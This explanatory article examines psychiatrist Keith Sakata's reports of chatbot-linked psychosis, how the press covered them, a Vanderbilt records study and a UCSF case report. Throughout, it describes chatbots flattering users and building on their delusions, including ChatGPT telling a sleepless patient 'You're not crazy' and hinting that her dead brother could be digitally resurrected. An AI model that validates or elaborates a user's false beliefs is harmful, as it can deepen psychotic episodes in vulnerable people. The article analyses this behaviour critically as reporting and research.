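# Keith Sakata's media interviews and press coverage of chatbot-linked psychosis

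## The August 2025 thread and the coverage that followed

On August 11, 2025, Keith Sakata, a psychiatry resident at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), wrote in a 12-part thread on X that he had seen 12 people hospitalized that year after "losing touch with reality because of AI". The popular name for such cases is "AI psychosis", meaning psychosis or delusions that appear or worsen alongside heavy chatbot use. Within two days Sakata was giving interviews, and over the following months national newspapers, magazines, podcasts and a glossary for health journalists mentioned his 12 patients.

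Sakata is a resident, a doctor who treats patients under supervision while training in a specialty. He also red-teams language models, trying to provoke harmful answers so that developers can find weak points, and advises on safety benchmarks, the standardized tests that developers use to compare models. Those details come from Slow Boring's *Chatbots may not be causing psychosis, but they’re probably making it worse*, an August 2025 interview in a politics newsletter. He has also advised Sunflower Sober, an addiction-recovery startup, according to TBPN Digest's *UCSF psychiatrist Dr. Keith Sakata has seen 12 AI-related hospitalizations* (2025), a summary of his appearance on a technology talk show. He therefore knew both the AI industry and hospital care, and he talked to reporters about product design as readily as about patients.

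Journalists tended to make Sakata, a psychiatry resident at UCSF, sound slightly more senior than he was. Dupré's article for the technology site Futurism, *Research Psychiatrist Warns He’s Seeing a Wave of AI Psychosis*, called him a "research psychiatrist", while most others used "psychiatrist". UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, published in fall 2026, was more exact about another trainee at the university, Karthik Sarma, listing him as "resident in psychiatry". "Psychiatrist" is imprecise but not false, since residents do much of the daily work on a psychiatric ward. "Research psychiatrist" is more misleading, because a reader could suppose that the number came from a study, when it came from Sakata's own caseload.

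### What the terms mean

Psychosis is a loss of contact with shared reality. It can involve delusions, which are false beliefs held despite contrary evidence, hallucinations, which are seeing or hearing things that are not there, and thinking too disorganized for others to follow. Sakata repeatedly told reporters that psychosis is a symptom, not a disease. He told the Washington Post that its triggers include drug use, trauma, sleep deprivation, fever and schizophrenia. The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran that article, as *What is ‘AI psychosis’ and how can ChatGPT affect your mental health?*. In Mashable's *What is AI psychosis?* (2025), he compared psychosis to a fever. A doctor cannot identify an illness from a fever alone, and likewise cannot conclude that a person has developed schizophrenia just because they became psychotic after weeks of talking to a chatbot.

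ChatGPT and its rivals run on large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next based on what the user and the chatbot have already written. If a conversation is full of talk about a secret mission, more talk about the mission becomes a likely continuation. Developers also train their models on people's ratings of the answers, and people often give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. This additional training leads to sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user even when the user is wrong.

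"AI psychosis" is hard to define because no diagnostic manual contains it. The National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?* applies the phrase both to people who develop delusions in association with heavy chatbot use and to people whose existing delusions deepen. The Association of Health Care Journalists' glossary entry, *AI Psychosis*, defines it more narrowly as an altered mental state, marked by paranoia and delusions, that can occur after a period of intense use. A patient who was already delusional before using a chatbot fits the first definition but not clearly the second. In a Lancet paper described in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026), John Torous and two co-authors have proposed dividing the label by the chatbot's role in the delusion, as catalyst, amplifier, co-author or object.

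Some specialists object to the word "psychosis". Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, analyzed a set of cases with colleagues and found clear delusions but no hallucinations or disordered thought, as he explained in Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*. James MacCabe, a professor of psychosis studies at the same college, called the term a misnomer in WIRED's *AI Psychosis Is Rarely Psychosis at All* and suggested "AI delusional disorder". A subscriber to the American Dialect Society's mailing list recorded both terms under the heading *AI psychosis, AI delusional disorder*. Sarma prefers "AI-associated psychosis" because "AI psychosis" implies that the chatbot caused the illness, which may not be true.

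### The thread

Sakata opened with the count and then defined psychosis as a break from "shared reality" that can show up as delusions, hallucinations or disorganized thinking. In his account, the brain predicts what reality will be, checks the prediction against the world and revises its beliefs. In psychosis, he wrote, the "update" step fails, and chatbots "slip right into that vulnerability". This is a simplified version of a serious idea in neuroscience, usually called predictive processing, and researchers still argue over how much of psychosis it explains.

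He then called a chatbot a "hallucinatory mirror", an image that combines the two properties of language models described earlier. Suppose a user writes that he may have been chosen for something. A friend would probably look doubtful. A chatbot bases its reply on what he wrote and, because its training rewarded agreement, is likely to build on the idea. The user reads the reply as outside confirmation and writes something bolder, which shapes the next reply. Nobody in this exchange provides the check against reality that the failing "update" step needs.

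As evidence that training produces this agreeableness, Sakata cited a finding by the AI company Anthropic that people rate answers more highly when the answers agree with them. He dated the finding to October 2024, but the paper was published in October 2023. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* reported that human raters, and the automated raters that developers train to imitate them, sometimes preferred a well-written answer that echoed the user's view to a correct one. If anything, the correct date strengthens Sakata's argument, since developers had the finding a year earlier than he indicated.

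At this point in the thread, he denied for the first time that AI causes psychosis. The people he had seen tended to have other risk factors, including "sleep loss, drugs, mood episodes", and he called AI the trigger "but not the gun". He added that "we're all vulnerable" because the intuition and abstract thinking that make people brilliant can also push them into psychosis. He ended by predicting that AI agents will know their users better than friends do, and asked whether these agents would tell people uncomfortable truths or keep validating them so that they never leave. He wrote that technology companies faced "a brutal choice" between keeping users happy, even if that meant reinforcing false beliefs, and risking losing them.

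Sakata wrote "because of AI" in the first post and denied that AI was the cause only several posts later. Few people read a thread to the end, and anyone who saw only the first post, or a screenshot of it, read a causal claim that he did not hold. The thread was also a clinician's observation on social media, not a case series, in which doctors describe a group of patients in enough detail for colleagues to judge the diagnoses.

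### Why it found a ready audience

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a Danish psychiatrist, had already suggested in a 2023 editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* that chatbots might set off delusions in people prone to psychosis. In the spring and summer of 2025, Rolling Stone, the New York Times and Futurism published accounts of users who had come to believe that ChatGPT was sentient, was channeling spirits or had revealed a conspiracy to them. Some had lost their homes or marriages, and a few had died.

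In July, Geoff Lewis, a venture capitalist whose firm had invested in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, posted that he had used the chatbot to uncover a "non-government agency" that had harmed more than 7,000 people. *Tech Industry Figures Suddenly Very Concerned That AI Use Is Leading to Psychotic Episodes* (Wilkins, 2025) described the alarm that followed among engineers and investors, who had until then said little about the problem. Lewis did not answer Wilkins's request for comment, and worried posts from his peers are not a diagnosis. Still, many of the people who would read Sakata's thread a few weeks later had just watched someone in their own industry appear to have a mental health crisis in public. TIME published an explainer on AI psychosis on August 5, six days before the thread.

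In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users then had, and withdrew the update within days after finding it overly sycophantic. OpenAI also acknowledged that the model had been validating doubts, fueling anger and urging impulsive actions. An update that lasted only days can hardly account for hospital admissions spread over more than half a year. But the episode introduced ordinary users to "sycophancy" as a technical term and showed them that a developer could make a model more flattering by accident.

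On August 4, OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT had at times "[fallen] short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". It hired specialists and added reminders to take breaks during long sessions, though Dupré reported that Futurism soon found the chatbot still missing obvious signs of crisis. Later that week the company replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Many users found the new model colder and protested, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within a day. Sakata's "brutal choice" between pleasing users and losing them was a fair description of what his readers had seen a few days before.

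Rebecca Ruiz of Mashable told Blum in *AI psychosis*, an interview for health journalists, that she already had the subject in mind after a New York Times story about a user's delusions. When she saw Sakata's post about 12 admissions, she thought, "That's an important data point in this broader conversation", and contacted him. Until then, reporters had relied heavily on users, relatives and chat transcripts. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association complained to the Washington Post that August that there were "just a lot of anecdotal stories". Sakata's count was also a collection of anecdotes, but he was better placed to observe the cases, and a number from a hospital doctor seemed like firmer evidence.

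### The coverage, from August 2025

The earliest articles were based on the thread. Dupré's piece appeared the same week and included no new interview, although she added her own explanation of language models and drew on Futurism's earlier investigations. Zafar (2025) wrote a similar article for the hardware site Wccftech, *Beware Of AI-Induced Psychosis, Warns Psychiatrist After Seeing 12 Cases So Far*. Dazed, a fashion and culture magazine, built a feature on AI companions partly around the thread.

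New interviews began on August 13, when Sakata appeared on the talk show TBPN and stressed that the 12 were his own patients, not a count for the whole hospital system. Mashable had published Ruiz's interview by August 16, and Business Insider ran a first-person piece by Sakata that month. The Washington Post interviewed him for its August 19 explainer, which other newspapers reprinted. The Post disclosed in the article that it has a content partnership with OpenAI. The Slow Boring interview followed later in August.

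On September 12, the Canadian broadcaster CBC interviewed Sakata for its medical program *White Coat, Black Art*. WIRED published an article on September 18 for which its reporter, Robert Hart, spoke with more than a dozen psychiatrists and researchers. Sakata was now one of several participants in a debate over whether the label made sense. He had also become more careful in his phrasing, telling Hart that AI had "played a significant role" in his patients' episodes, a considerably weaker claim than his earlier "because of AI".

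The Wall Street Journal covered Sakata again in late December, in an article on psychiatrists who had reviewed the files of dozens of patients. Futurism promptly summarized the article under a stronger headline than the Journal's, *Doctors Say AI Use Is Almost Certainly Linked to Developing Psychosis* (2025). Sakata was also a guest on the podcast Science Vs, in an episode that includes a line very close to one he had given Mashable, that psychosis thrives "when reality stops pushing back".

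The new interviews generally represented Sakata's view more accurately than the write-ups did. When reporters questioned him, he denied near the start of his answers that AI was the cause. He told Mashable, "I don't think AI causes psychosis", and told Slow Boring much the same. The Wccftech headline used "AI-induced psychosis", although Zafar's article explains that the danger is to people already predisposed. The writer at Dazed also used "AI-induced". Futurism's headline called the 12 admissions a "wave".

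Details also changed as one outlet summarized another. Mashable reported that several of the 12 patients had been isolated and lonely. In the AHCJ glossary, which condenses the Mashable and Futurism articles, the patients Sakata knew "were isolated". The same entry lists romance, spirituality and grandiose ideas as the three common themes of such cases, without attribution and directly after a paragraph about Sakata. Those themes came from Etienne Brisson, who founded the support group The Human Line Project after a relative had delusions, and they describe the people who contact his group.

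The repetition could also make the evidence look larger than it was. Between mid-August and mid-September, TBPN, Mashable, the Washington Post, Slow Boring and WIRED all reported a dozen patients, but they all got the figure from Sakata, and it referred to the same 12 people each time.

In 2026 publications also interviewed other clinicians about chatbot-linked psychosis. Harvard Gazette interviewed Torous in April, and UCSF's magazine interviewed Sarma, who founded the university's AI in Mental Health Research Group. His team is inviting patients at UCSF's psychiatric clinics to share their chatbot conversation logs, which the researchers will compare with what they know about each patient's mental health.

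## What Sakata said about his patients

Sakata told Slow Boring that the 12 patients had severe psychotic symptoms and had gone through medical screening before entering inpatient psychiatric care. In medical screening, staff look for physical causes, usually by running blood and urine tests and checking for drugs and infection, and sometimes by ordering a brain scan. They do this partly because delirium, a state of confusion that illness or medication can cause, can look much like psychosis but needs different treatment. The screening makes it less likely that Sakata mistook a purely physical illness for a psychiatric one, but many of the patients had other risk factors, including pregnancy, infection, mental illness and substance use.

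The interviews differ on how common these risk factors were. Slow Boring says "many" of the patients had them, while a video report by Kaylee Carey of Straight Arrow News says "all" did. Medscape's *AI Psychosis* (2025), an article for physicians, adds that stress, poor sleep and isolation were common in the days before the symptoms escalated. Mashable describes the patients as young and middle-aged adults. None of these accounts gives the number of patients with each risk factor. This is a serious gap because stimulant drugs and mania can each produce psychosis within days. The chatbot might be a minor detail if ten of the 12 patients had taken stimulants, but it would be harder to dismiss if only one had.

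According to Slow Boring, the patients had all recently used chatbots such as ChatGPT obsessively. Sakata counted only patients who had used chatbots, which excluded anyone who became psychotic without using one, so this shared trait is less informative than it sounds.

It is also unclear whether the chatbot use or the psychosis came first. Mashable reported that the patients had been firmly rooted in reality before using AI, and that some began by exploring complex problems and later developed delusions. But in Carey's report, Sakata says on camera that the patients already had "early signs of psychosis" when AI got involved and reinforced their distorted thinking. The two versions may be compatible, since early signs such as poor sleep and withdrawal are easy to miss, or he may have had different patients in mind. Carey's version deserves somewhat more weight because it records Sakata's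 own words, while Mashable paraphrased him.

Medscape reported that in several cases the symptoms seemed to intensify over only a few days of sustained chatbot use. For comparison, it cited a Yale study in which an average of about 22 months passed between the first changes and a full psychotic episode. The two periods are not quite comparable, because the 22 months cover the whole build-up and the few days cover only the final escalation. Patients who already had early signs could have been many months into that build-up. Drugs, mania and lack of sleep could also explain a rapid decline.

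### How he knew about the chatbot use

Most of the 12 patients told Sakata about their chatbot conversations themselves and showed him transcripts, usually on their phones and in one case on paper. In the other cases, relatives mentioned that the patient had used AI to develop a deeply held theory before losing touch with reality. Sakata gave these details to the Washington Post, and The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted the article. According to Medscape, he also consulted roommates and the clinicians who treated the patients outside the hospital. Psychiatrists routinely seek accounts from other people because a person in the middle of an episode often cannot say when it began.

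The transcripts are unusually good evidence because Sakata could read what the chatbot had written. When a patient believes that the television is sending messages, the doctor has only the patient's word for what the messages were. But patients could choose which conversations to show him, and a transcript does not show what the user believed before the conversation. The relatives' accounts are weaker evidence because families trying to explain a sudden illness tend to remember whatever was new in the person's life, which in 2025 was often a chatbot.

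### The number from August to December

In late December, The Wall Street Journal's *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis Say Doctors* reported that Sakata had treated 12 hospitalized patients and three in an outpatient clinic, 15 in total. The number of inpatients had not changed since August. Accounts differed on the period in which he had seen them.

| Account | Date in 2025 | Number and period |
|---|---|---|
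| Sakata's thread | August 11 | 12 people hospitalized in 2025 |
| TBPN Digest | August 13 | 12 inpatients "in the past year", from his own caseload |
| Mashable | August 16 | 12 people hospitalized so far in 2025 |
| The Philadelphia Inquirer | August 19 | A dozen people admitted so far in 2025 |
| Slow Boring | Late August | A dozen inpatients, a "relatively small fraction" of those he treats |
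| WIRED | September 18 | A dozen cases in 2025 severe enough for hospital |
| Medscape | December | 12 people treated "over just a few months" |
| The Wall Street Journal | Late December | 12 inpatients and three outpatients |

The monthly rate depends on the period in which Sakata saw the 12 patients. Twelve between January 1 and August 11 is about 1.6 a month, while 12 in a full year is one a month. "A few months" would imply a faster rate than either. Sakata's thread and three of the interviews give the calendar year. "The past year" appears only in TBPN Digest's summary of a talk show and is probably a loose paraphrase.

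The inpatient figure, which did not change in more than four months, is harder to explain. At the earlier rate, Sakata would have seen about seven more such patients by late December. He may have been working elsewhere, since residents rotate between wards and clinics, and the three outpatients would fit that explanation. Alternatively, he may have stayed on the ward and seen no new cases, or the Journal may have reused the August figure. Without knowing which happened, nobody can tell from the two counts whether the problem was growing or shrinking.

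Futurism's summary of the Journal article mentioned the 12 inpatients but not the three outpatients, so its readers saw the same number as in August. Both publications also wrote that the patients had "AI-induced psychosis", despite Sakata's denials.

### What a caseload count can show

Sakata's count is good evidence that some people who need hospital care for psychosis have been using chatbots intensely, and that the conversations can become part of their delusions. It gives other doctors a reason to look for similar patients. It cannot show how common such cases are, because he did not say how many patients he treated in total. It also cannot show whether the patients would have been less ill without the chatbot.

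Coincidence could produce a dozen such cases. A hospital ward might admit 200 people with psychosis in a year, half of whom use chatbots, as many of their neighbors do. If a doctor asked every patient about chatbots, about 100 would say yes, even if chatbots had no effect on psychosis. Most would have used one for recipes or homework. But if 12 of them talked to a chatbot for hours every day, the doctor would meet 12 people who, by coincidence, became psychotic after a period of intense use. Chance could easily move that number up or down by three or four. These figures are invented, and the real share of heavy users on Sakata's ward could be much lower or higher.

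The doctor found 12 heavy chatbot users among 200 psychosis patients. To find out whether that is more than coincidence would produce, he or she needs a comparison group of people without psychosis who are of similar age, come from the same city, and answer the same questions in the same year. Patients with broken bones at the same hospital might do. If 6% of them are heavy chatbot users, one would expect 12 among the psychosis patients too. If only 2% are, one would expect four, and the other eight need an explanation.

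Even then, harm from chatbots might not be the explanation. A person in early psychosis may be awake all night with a new idea and turn to a chatbot because of it, which would make the heavy use a symptom. To tell the two apart, researchers need to know whether the heavy use began before the first signs of psychosis. Chat logs like those Sarma's team is collecting could help, because they record what a patient wrote as the illness developed.

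Sakata claims that chatbots make psychotic episodes worse. Testing this would require comparing people with psychosis who use chatbots with others who have similar risk factors but do not use them. If the chatbot users became ill faster, had more severe symptoms or stayed in the hospital longer, that would support his claim. His 12 patients cannot settle the question because all of them used chatbots.

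Some clinicians have reported how many people they evaluated as well as how many cases they saw. A forensic psychiatrist at the University of California, Davis, reported two cases among about 30 people she had evaluated in 2025, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (2026). That is about 7%, but two cases are too few for a reliable percentage, and forensic psychiatrists assess people involved in legal cases, who are not typical patients.

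### The Vanderbilt records study

On October 7, 2026, Zachary Bergson and colleagues at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee published a much larger count in *JAMA Psychiatry*. They reviewed the center's medical records because clinicians there had noticed more patients arriving with delusions related to AI, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). The study covered 215,712 patients who received mental health care between December 1, 2022, the day after ChatGPT's release, and April 15, 2026.

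The researchers searched 578,058 records for words related to AI, kept the patients diagnosed with psychosis and then read the entries themselves, according to Jason Lee's Korean article *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가* ("What is 'AI psychosis'?", 2026). The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как прошло исследование о влиянии ИИ на психику* (2026) that the search left 187 entries about 73 patients.

The team classified 28 of the 73 as having AI psychosis, defined as psychosis linked with the use of an AI chatbot. In practice, the researchers applied the label when they judged that chatbot use had worsened the patient's symptoms. Another 28 had delusions about AI, but their records showed no sign that they had used it. The remaining 17 used chatbots in ordinary ways. A simple search for psychotic patients who talked about AI would therefore have found at least twice as many cases as the researchers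 accepted. Sakata's evidence is fairly strong on this point, since most of his patients showed him their actual conversations.

The 28 cases amount to 0.013% of the 215,712 patients, or about one in 7,700. These patients had received mental health care of any kind, and most people who seek such care have never been psychotic, so the percentage measures neither the share of psychosis patients whom chatbots affected nor the risk to an average chatbot user.

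Psychiatric News led with a different result. Of the 28 patients with AI psychosis, 17, or 61%, were in their first episode, compared with 29% of those who had delusions about AI without using it. According to Lee, the share among everyday users was 17.6%, which is three of 17 people. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in the early stages are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. Other explanations are possible. First episodes usually begin in young adulthood, and young adults may use chatbots more. Doctors may also ask more questions when a patient becomes psychotic for the first time. The groups are so small that reclassifying a handful of patients would noticeably change the percentages.

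The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases. The chatbot was the object of the delusion in about a fifth. They found only three patients in whom it had set off new symptoms. This agrees with Sakata's statement to Carey that his patients had early signs before AI became involved. It fits less well with Mashable's description of people who had been firmly rooted in reality.

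Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and the researchers noted that model's documented sycophancy. But the number of people using chatbots also grew enormously in those two years. From the summer of 2025, clinicians had also read about AI psychosis, which gave them more reason to mention a patient's chatbot use in their notes. Either change could have raised the number of recorded cases regardless of the model.

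The study has other weaknesses. It comes from a single medical center, and nobody has clinically validated the rating system used to classify patients. It also relies on clinicians' records, which would miss chatbot use if no one asked about it, so, as Lee notes, the true number may well be higher. But a doctor who expects to see AI psychosis may also blame a chatbot that had little to do with the illness. The everyday users are a helpful comparison, but they too had psychosis. Without a group of people who did not, the study cannot show whether heavy chatbot use is more common among those who become psychotic.

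The study supports Sakata's account by finding similar patients at another hospital, most of whom also had existing symptoms that had worsened. It gives less support to the idea that such patients are common. Vanderbilt's 24 cases after the release of GPT-4o work out to about one a month for the whole medical center, while Sakata alone counted about 1.6 a month in 2025. Local habits may explain some of the difference, since many people in San Francisco work with AI. Sakata was also interested in the subject and could ask patients directly, while the Vanderbilt team had to rely on old notes. He may also have used a looser definition of a case.

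At Vanderbilt's rate, an individual psychiatrist could easily go a year without seeing such a patient. Darlene King, who chairs the American Psychiatric Association's committee on mental health technology, told Mashable in August 2025 that she had not yet treated one. John Torous, who works at a Boston hospital, told Harvard Gazette in April 2026 that he had expected a wave of patients in his clinic after reading the news, but that it never came.

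## Whether chatbots cause psychosis: his answer and the objections

Sakata gave two answers in his thread to the question of whether chatbots cause psychosis. He first wrote "because of AI", and later called AI the trigger "but not the gun". Later that month he told Slow Boring, "A.I. isn't causing psychosis. People come in with vulnerabilities." He added that AI was "accelerating and intensifying the severity" of their episodes.

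Most headlines, such as Wccftech's "AI-induced psychosis", were closer to the first post. NewsNation's *‘AI psychosis’ warnings grow as more depend on chatbots for support* quoted "because of AI" in its second paragraph. Slow Boring's headline was an exception because it included both the denial and the claim that chatbots make psychosis worse. Futurism's December summary of the Wall Street Journal report had an "Almost Certainly Linked" headline, which suggests that chatbots start the illness, although the article noted that psychiatrists were wary of saying so. Slashdot summarized the same report under a milder headline, *AI Chatbots May Be Linked to Psychosis, Say Doctors*.

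### Four possible relationships

The possible answers differ in what would have happened to the patient without the chatbot. If the chatbot was the sole cause, the patient had no particular vulnerability and would have stayed well. If it was a trigger, the patient was already vulnerable but might have gone years, or a lifetime, without an episode. If it exacerbated an episode, the episode had already begun or was on its way, and the conversations made it worse, longer or earlier. Heavy use could also be an early symptom, in which case the patient would have become just as ill without a chatbot. The line between trigger and exacerbation is blurry because both can make an episode come earlier. Bringing an episode on a week early is exacerbation, but if it comes ten years early, the chatbot looks much more like a trigger.

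| Sakata's statement | Where he made it | What it best fits |
|---|---|---|
| People lost touch with reality "because of AI" | X, first post | Sole cause or trigger |
| AI is the trigger "but not the gun" | X, later post | Trigger |
| AI is "accelerating and intensifying the severity" | Slow Boring, August | Exacerbation |
| AI "played a significant role" | WIRED, September | Trigger or exacerbation |
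| Patients already had "early signs of psychosis" | Carey's video report | Exacerbation |
| The chatbot is "complicit in cycling that delusion" | The Wall Street Journal, December | Exacerbation |

Sakata's statements lean toward the view that chatbots worsen psychosis rather than cause it, and the word "trigger" comes from the thread. He does not address the possibility that heavy chatbot use is a symptom of psychosis in any of these statements.

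A trigger is also a cause in the everyday sense, even if it only affects someone who is already vulnerable. University of Michigan Medical School's *AI and psychosis* lists a first experience with a strong drug, a breakup and the loss of a job as events that can set off psychosis in such a person. Most people would accept that the drug caused the episode. So Sakata's denial fits his thread only if "causing" means that a chatbot produces the illness on its own. Kevin Caridad, a psychotherapist whom the Washington Post also interviewed, took a similar position. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's version of the article, Caridad doubted that AI gives people new conditions but called it the "snowflake that destabilizes the avalanche".

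Sakata said most clearly that chatbots exacerbate delusions in his December remark to the Journal. The technology "might not introduce the delusion", he said, but the person presents the delusion as reality, and the computer accepts it and reflects it back. He called the computer "complicit", an odd word for a program, which has no intentions, but consistent with his view because an accomplice joins in something another person started. The Journal nevertheless described his patients as having "AI-induced psychosis", which means that the chatbot started it.

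### How he thinks it happens

Sakata's explanation begins with the "update" step, in which the brain revises a belief that events have contradicted. A man who suspects that a stranger is following him would normally drop the idea when the stranger turns down a side street. In psychosis the revision fails, and he may decide that a second follower has taken over. Sakata has not described any test of how the 12 patients revised their beliefs, so applying this disputed theory to them is his interpretation.

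A chatbot could matter most while a person is still unsure. In *The Rise of “AI Psychosis”*, Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues point out that people hold delusions with varying conviction. A patient who half believes an idea may still give it up but may be impossible to persuade once certain, so even a modest push toward certainty can matter.

The next part of his explanation, that chatbots agree with delusional ideas and elaborate on them, has the best evidence. Sakata cited research on sycophancy, and Dupré's *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (2026) described an analysis of real conversations in which chatbots frequently reinforced delusional and even dangerous beliefs. Jutla and colleagues explain that a model continues the user's false statements and can also draw on the many common delusions in its training data, so it can make the idea more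 detailed and persuasive than the user's original version.

They illustrate this with a video by the YouTuber Eddy Burback, who told ChatGPT that he had been the smartest baby of 1996 and that someone was following him. ChatGPT eventually advised him to wrap foil around his temples, his wrists and a jar of baby food. Burback was joking throughout, so the video shows how the chatbot replied but can't show how such replies affect someone who is ill.

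According to Dupré's *New Paper Proposes What Really Causes AI Psychosis* (2026), psychiatrists at King's College London and a German university have proposed that sycophancy works together with two other chatbot features. They think chatbots also win trust by copying a user's way of speaking and tailoring their answers closely to that person. They call the result an "amplification spiral". Researchers could test this hypothesis by changing one feature at a time.

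Sakata also believes that long conversations drift. "You talk to it long enough, it starts to hallucinate, too," he told Slow Boring. The joke blurs two meanings of the word, because a chatbot "hallucinates" only in the sense that it produces a false statement. According to Longreads's summary of her remarks, Amanda Askell, who works on the behavior of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, has also said that chatbots in long conversations can have trouble detecting and correcting a drift into absurdity. Morrin and his co-authors described a "slippery slope" in which the chatbot amplifies a theme, the user becomes more engaged, and the theme grows further, Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) reported.

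The weakest part of the argument is the claim that this agreement makes the illness worse. Agreeable replies are well documented, but their effect on a patient is much harder to measure, and a chatbot could also do harm in another way. John Torous told the Harvard Gazette that people in such cases often stay up all night and withdraw from others, which can push someone with a genetic predisposition into psychosis. An absorbing video game could do the same. If lost sleep causes most of the harm, a less flattering chatbot would help only if people spent less time with it. Sakata's cases are not enough to separate the two explanations, since he described patients who had both slept badly and talked to chatbots obsessively.

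### Shared delusions and cigarettes

Sakata compared the relationship between user and chatbot to folie à deux, or shared psychotic disorder, in which two people with early delusions reinforce each other. The comparison fits the exchange between user and chatbot well. In the classic form, one person is already deluded and someone close to them adopts the belief. With a chatbot, the user usually brings the idea and the chatbot takes it up.

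Jutla and colleagues object that a folie à deux needs two individuals, and that treating a statistical model as an individual is part of the danger. They prefer the myth of Narcissus, who fell in love with his own reflection. Sakata's "hallucinatory mirror" is almost the same image, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. But a chatbot, unlike a reflection, can supply claims that the user had not thought of. The comparison to folie à deux captures that better, even though it makes the chatbot sound like a person.

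His comparison with cigarettes works less well. He said that cigarettes do not cause lung cancer in all smokers but raise the risk, and that "A.I. works the same way". Most smokers never get lung cancer, but cigarettes do cause it in many people who would not otherwise have got it. If AI worked the same way, it would cause psychosis in some people who would otherwise have stayed well, which Sakata had just denied in the same interview. Smoking also endangers people with no special predisposition, while he says that chatbots exploit existing vulnerabilities.

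The evidence on smoking is also different, because researchers compared large numbers of smokers and nonsmokers over many years. *AI psychosis isn't really psychosis*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, argues that only long-term data like this could show that AI causes psychosis in people who would not otherwise have developed it, and that chatbots are too new for such data to exist. Sakata's comparison with alcohol and poor sleep suits his position better, because both can worsen psychosis in people who already have it.

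### The objections

MacCabe, one of the experts in WIRED's article, prefers the term "AI delusional disorder" because the reported cases seemed to involve only delusions. Delusions alone count as psychosis under the definition in Sakata's thread, so the disagreement is partly about how to use the word.

The two sides may also have been describing different people. Morrin's team worked from 17 media reports, according to Jutla and colleagues. Reporters rely on chat logs and on people well enough to tell their story, and hallucinations or confused thinking are hard to detect from either. Sakata's patients were in the hospital with severe symptoms. MacCabe's term may fit many of the people in the news but fit some hospital patients badly. It also puts "AI" before the name of the disorder, which hints at a cause just as "AI psychosis" does.

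Jutla and colleagues are more concerned about the term "AI-induced", which they argue hides the patient's underlying vulnerability and gives the technology an undeserved mystique. They also note that journalists have applied such labels to people whose symptoms were those of depression. Sarma's term "AI-associated psychosis" does not imply a cause, but it still implies that the illness is psychosis.

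Sarma's main objection is that heavy chatbot use may itself be a symptom. He told UCSF Magazine about a patient with bipolar disorder who takes many showers during manic episodes. The showers are an early sign of the mania and do not cause it. Likewise, a person who is becoming psychotic may talk to a chatbot more and bring delusions into the conversation. This could explain everything in Sakata's count, including the transcripts.

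But a chatbot, unlike a shower, can agree with a delusion. Torous makes a similar point about television, saying he can convince a patient that the television is not talking to them, because it only transmits one way, but a chatbot does reply. A symptom can also make an illness worse. People in a manic episode sleep very little, and the lack of sleep intensifies the mania. Heavy chatbot use could likewise start as a symptom and then deepen the delusion.

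Sarma does not rule this out. In *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, by López González, he says another possibility is that chatbots make people who were going to become ill do so faster or more severely. He also says chatbots might trigger psychosis, as drugs and lost sleep do. He thinks a chatbot is unlikely to do this to someone with no vulnerability at all, but says nobody knows for sure. His position is therefore closer to Sakata's than UCSF Magazine's headline answer, "Probably not", might suggest.

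Torous told the Harvard Gazette that press reports may leave out medical context, such as a family history of schizophrenia, and that any case involving AI now gets the label. He considers it "very rare" for a chatbot to be the catalyst, by which he means that it sets off symptoms in someone with no history of psychotic illness. The Vanderbilt researchers likewise judged that chatbots had mostly amplified existing symptoms. Torous's warning about missing context applies less to the judgment of Sakata, who examined his patients and could read their records. It applies more to anyone who learned about those patients from an interview, because Sakata never described any of them in enough detail for readers to judge the cause.

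### A case with medical records

Four of Sakata's UCSF colleagues, including Sarma, did publish such a description. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes Ms. A, a 26-year-old medical professional who had never been psychotic or manic. She took an antidepressant and a stimulant for depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. She had worked with language models and understood how they function, but had not used chatbots.

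After 36 hours without sleep while on call, Ms. A began using GPT-4o, partly for everyday questions at first. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier, and she wondered whether he had left a digital version of himself for her to find. On another sleepless night, she urged the chatbot to use "magical realism energy" to unlock information about him. ChatGPT warned that it could not replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging, and later wrote, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something."

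Several hours later she entered a psychiatric hospital, agitated and disorganized, talking fast and jumping between ideas. She believed that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her brother. Doctors stopped the stimulant, reduced the antidepressant and tried several antipsychotics. Her delusions disappeared, and she went home after seven days.

Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the other two drugs. She went back to ChatGPT, which she named Alfred after Batman's butler. By then it was running on GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Three months later, after losing sleep on a trip, she again believed that she was in contact with her brother. She also believed that ChatGPT was taking over her phone. She spent three more days in the hospital and recovered on the same antipsychotic.

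The relapse is the most informative part of the case. Lost sleep, the stimulant and heavy chatbot use preceded both episodes, but Pierre and colleagues found that the second set of delusions arose largely without encouragement from ChatGPT. They accept that this supports the view that the chatbot's role was coincidental. However, the two episodes are not fully comparable, because she had also stopped her antipsychotic before the relapse, and having had one episode may make another easier to trigger. For the first episode, they concluded from the chat logs that the chatbot had helped the delusions form and was not just their subject, as a television might be.

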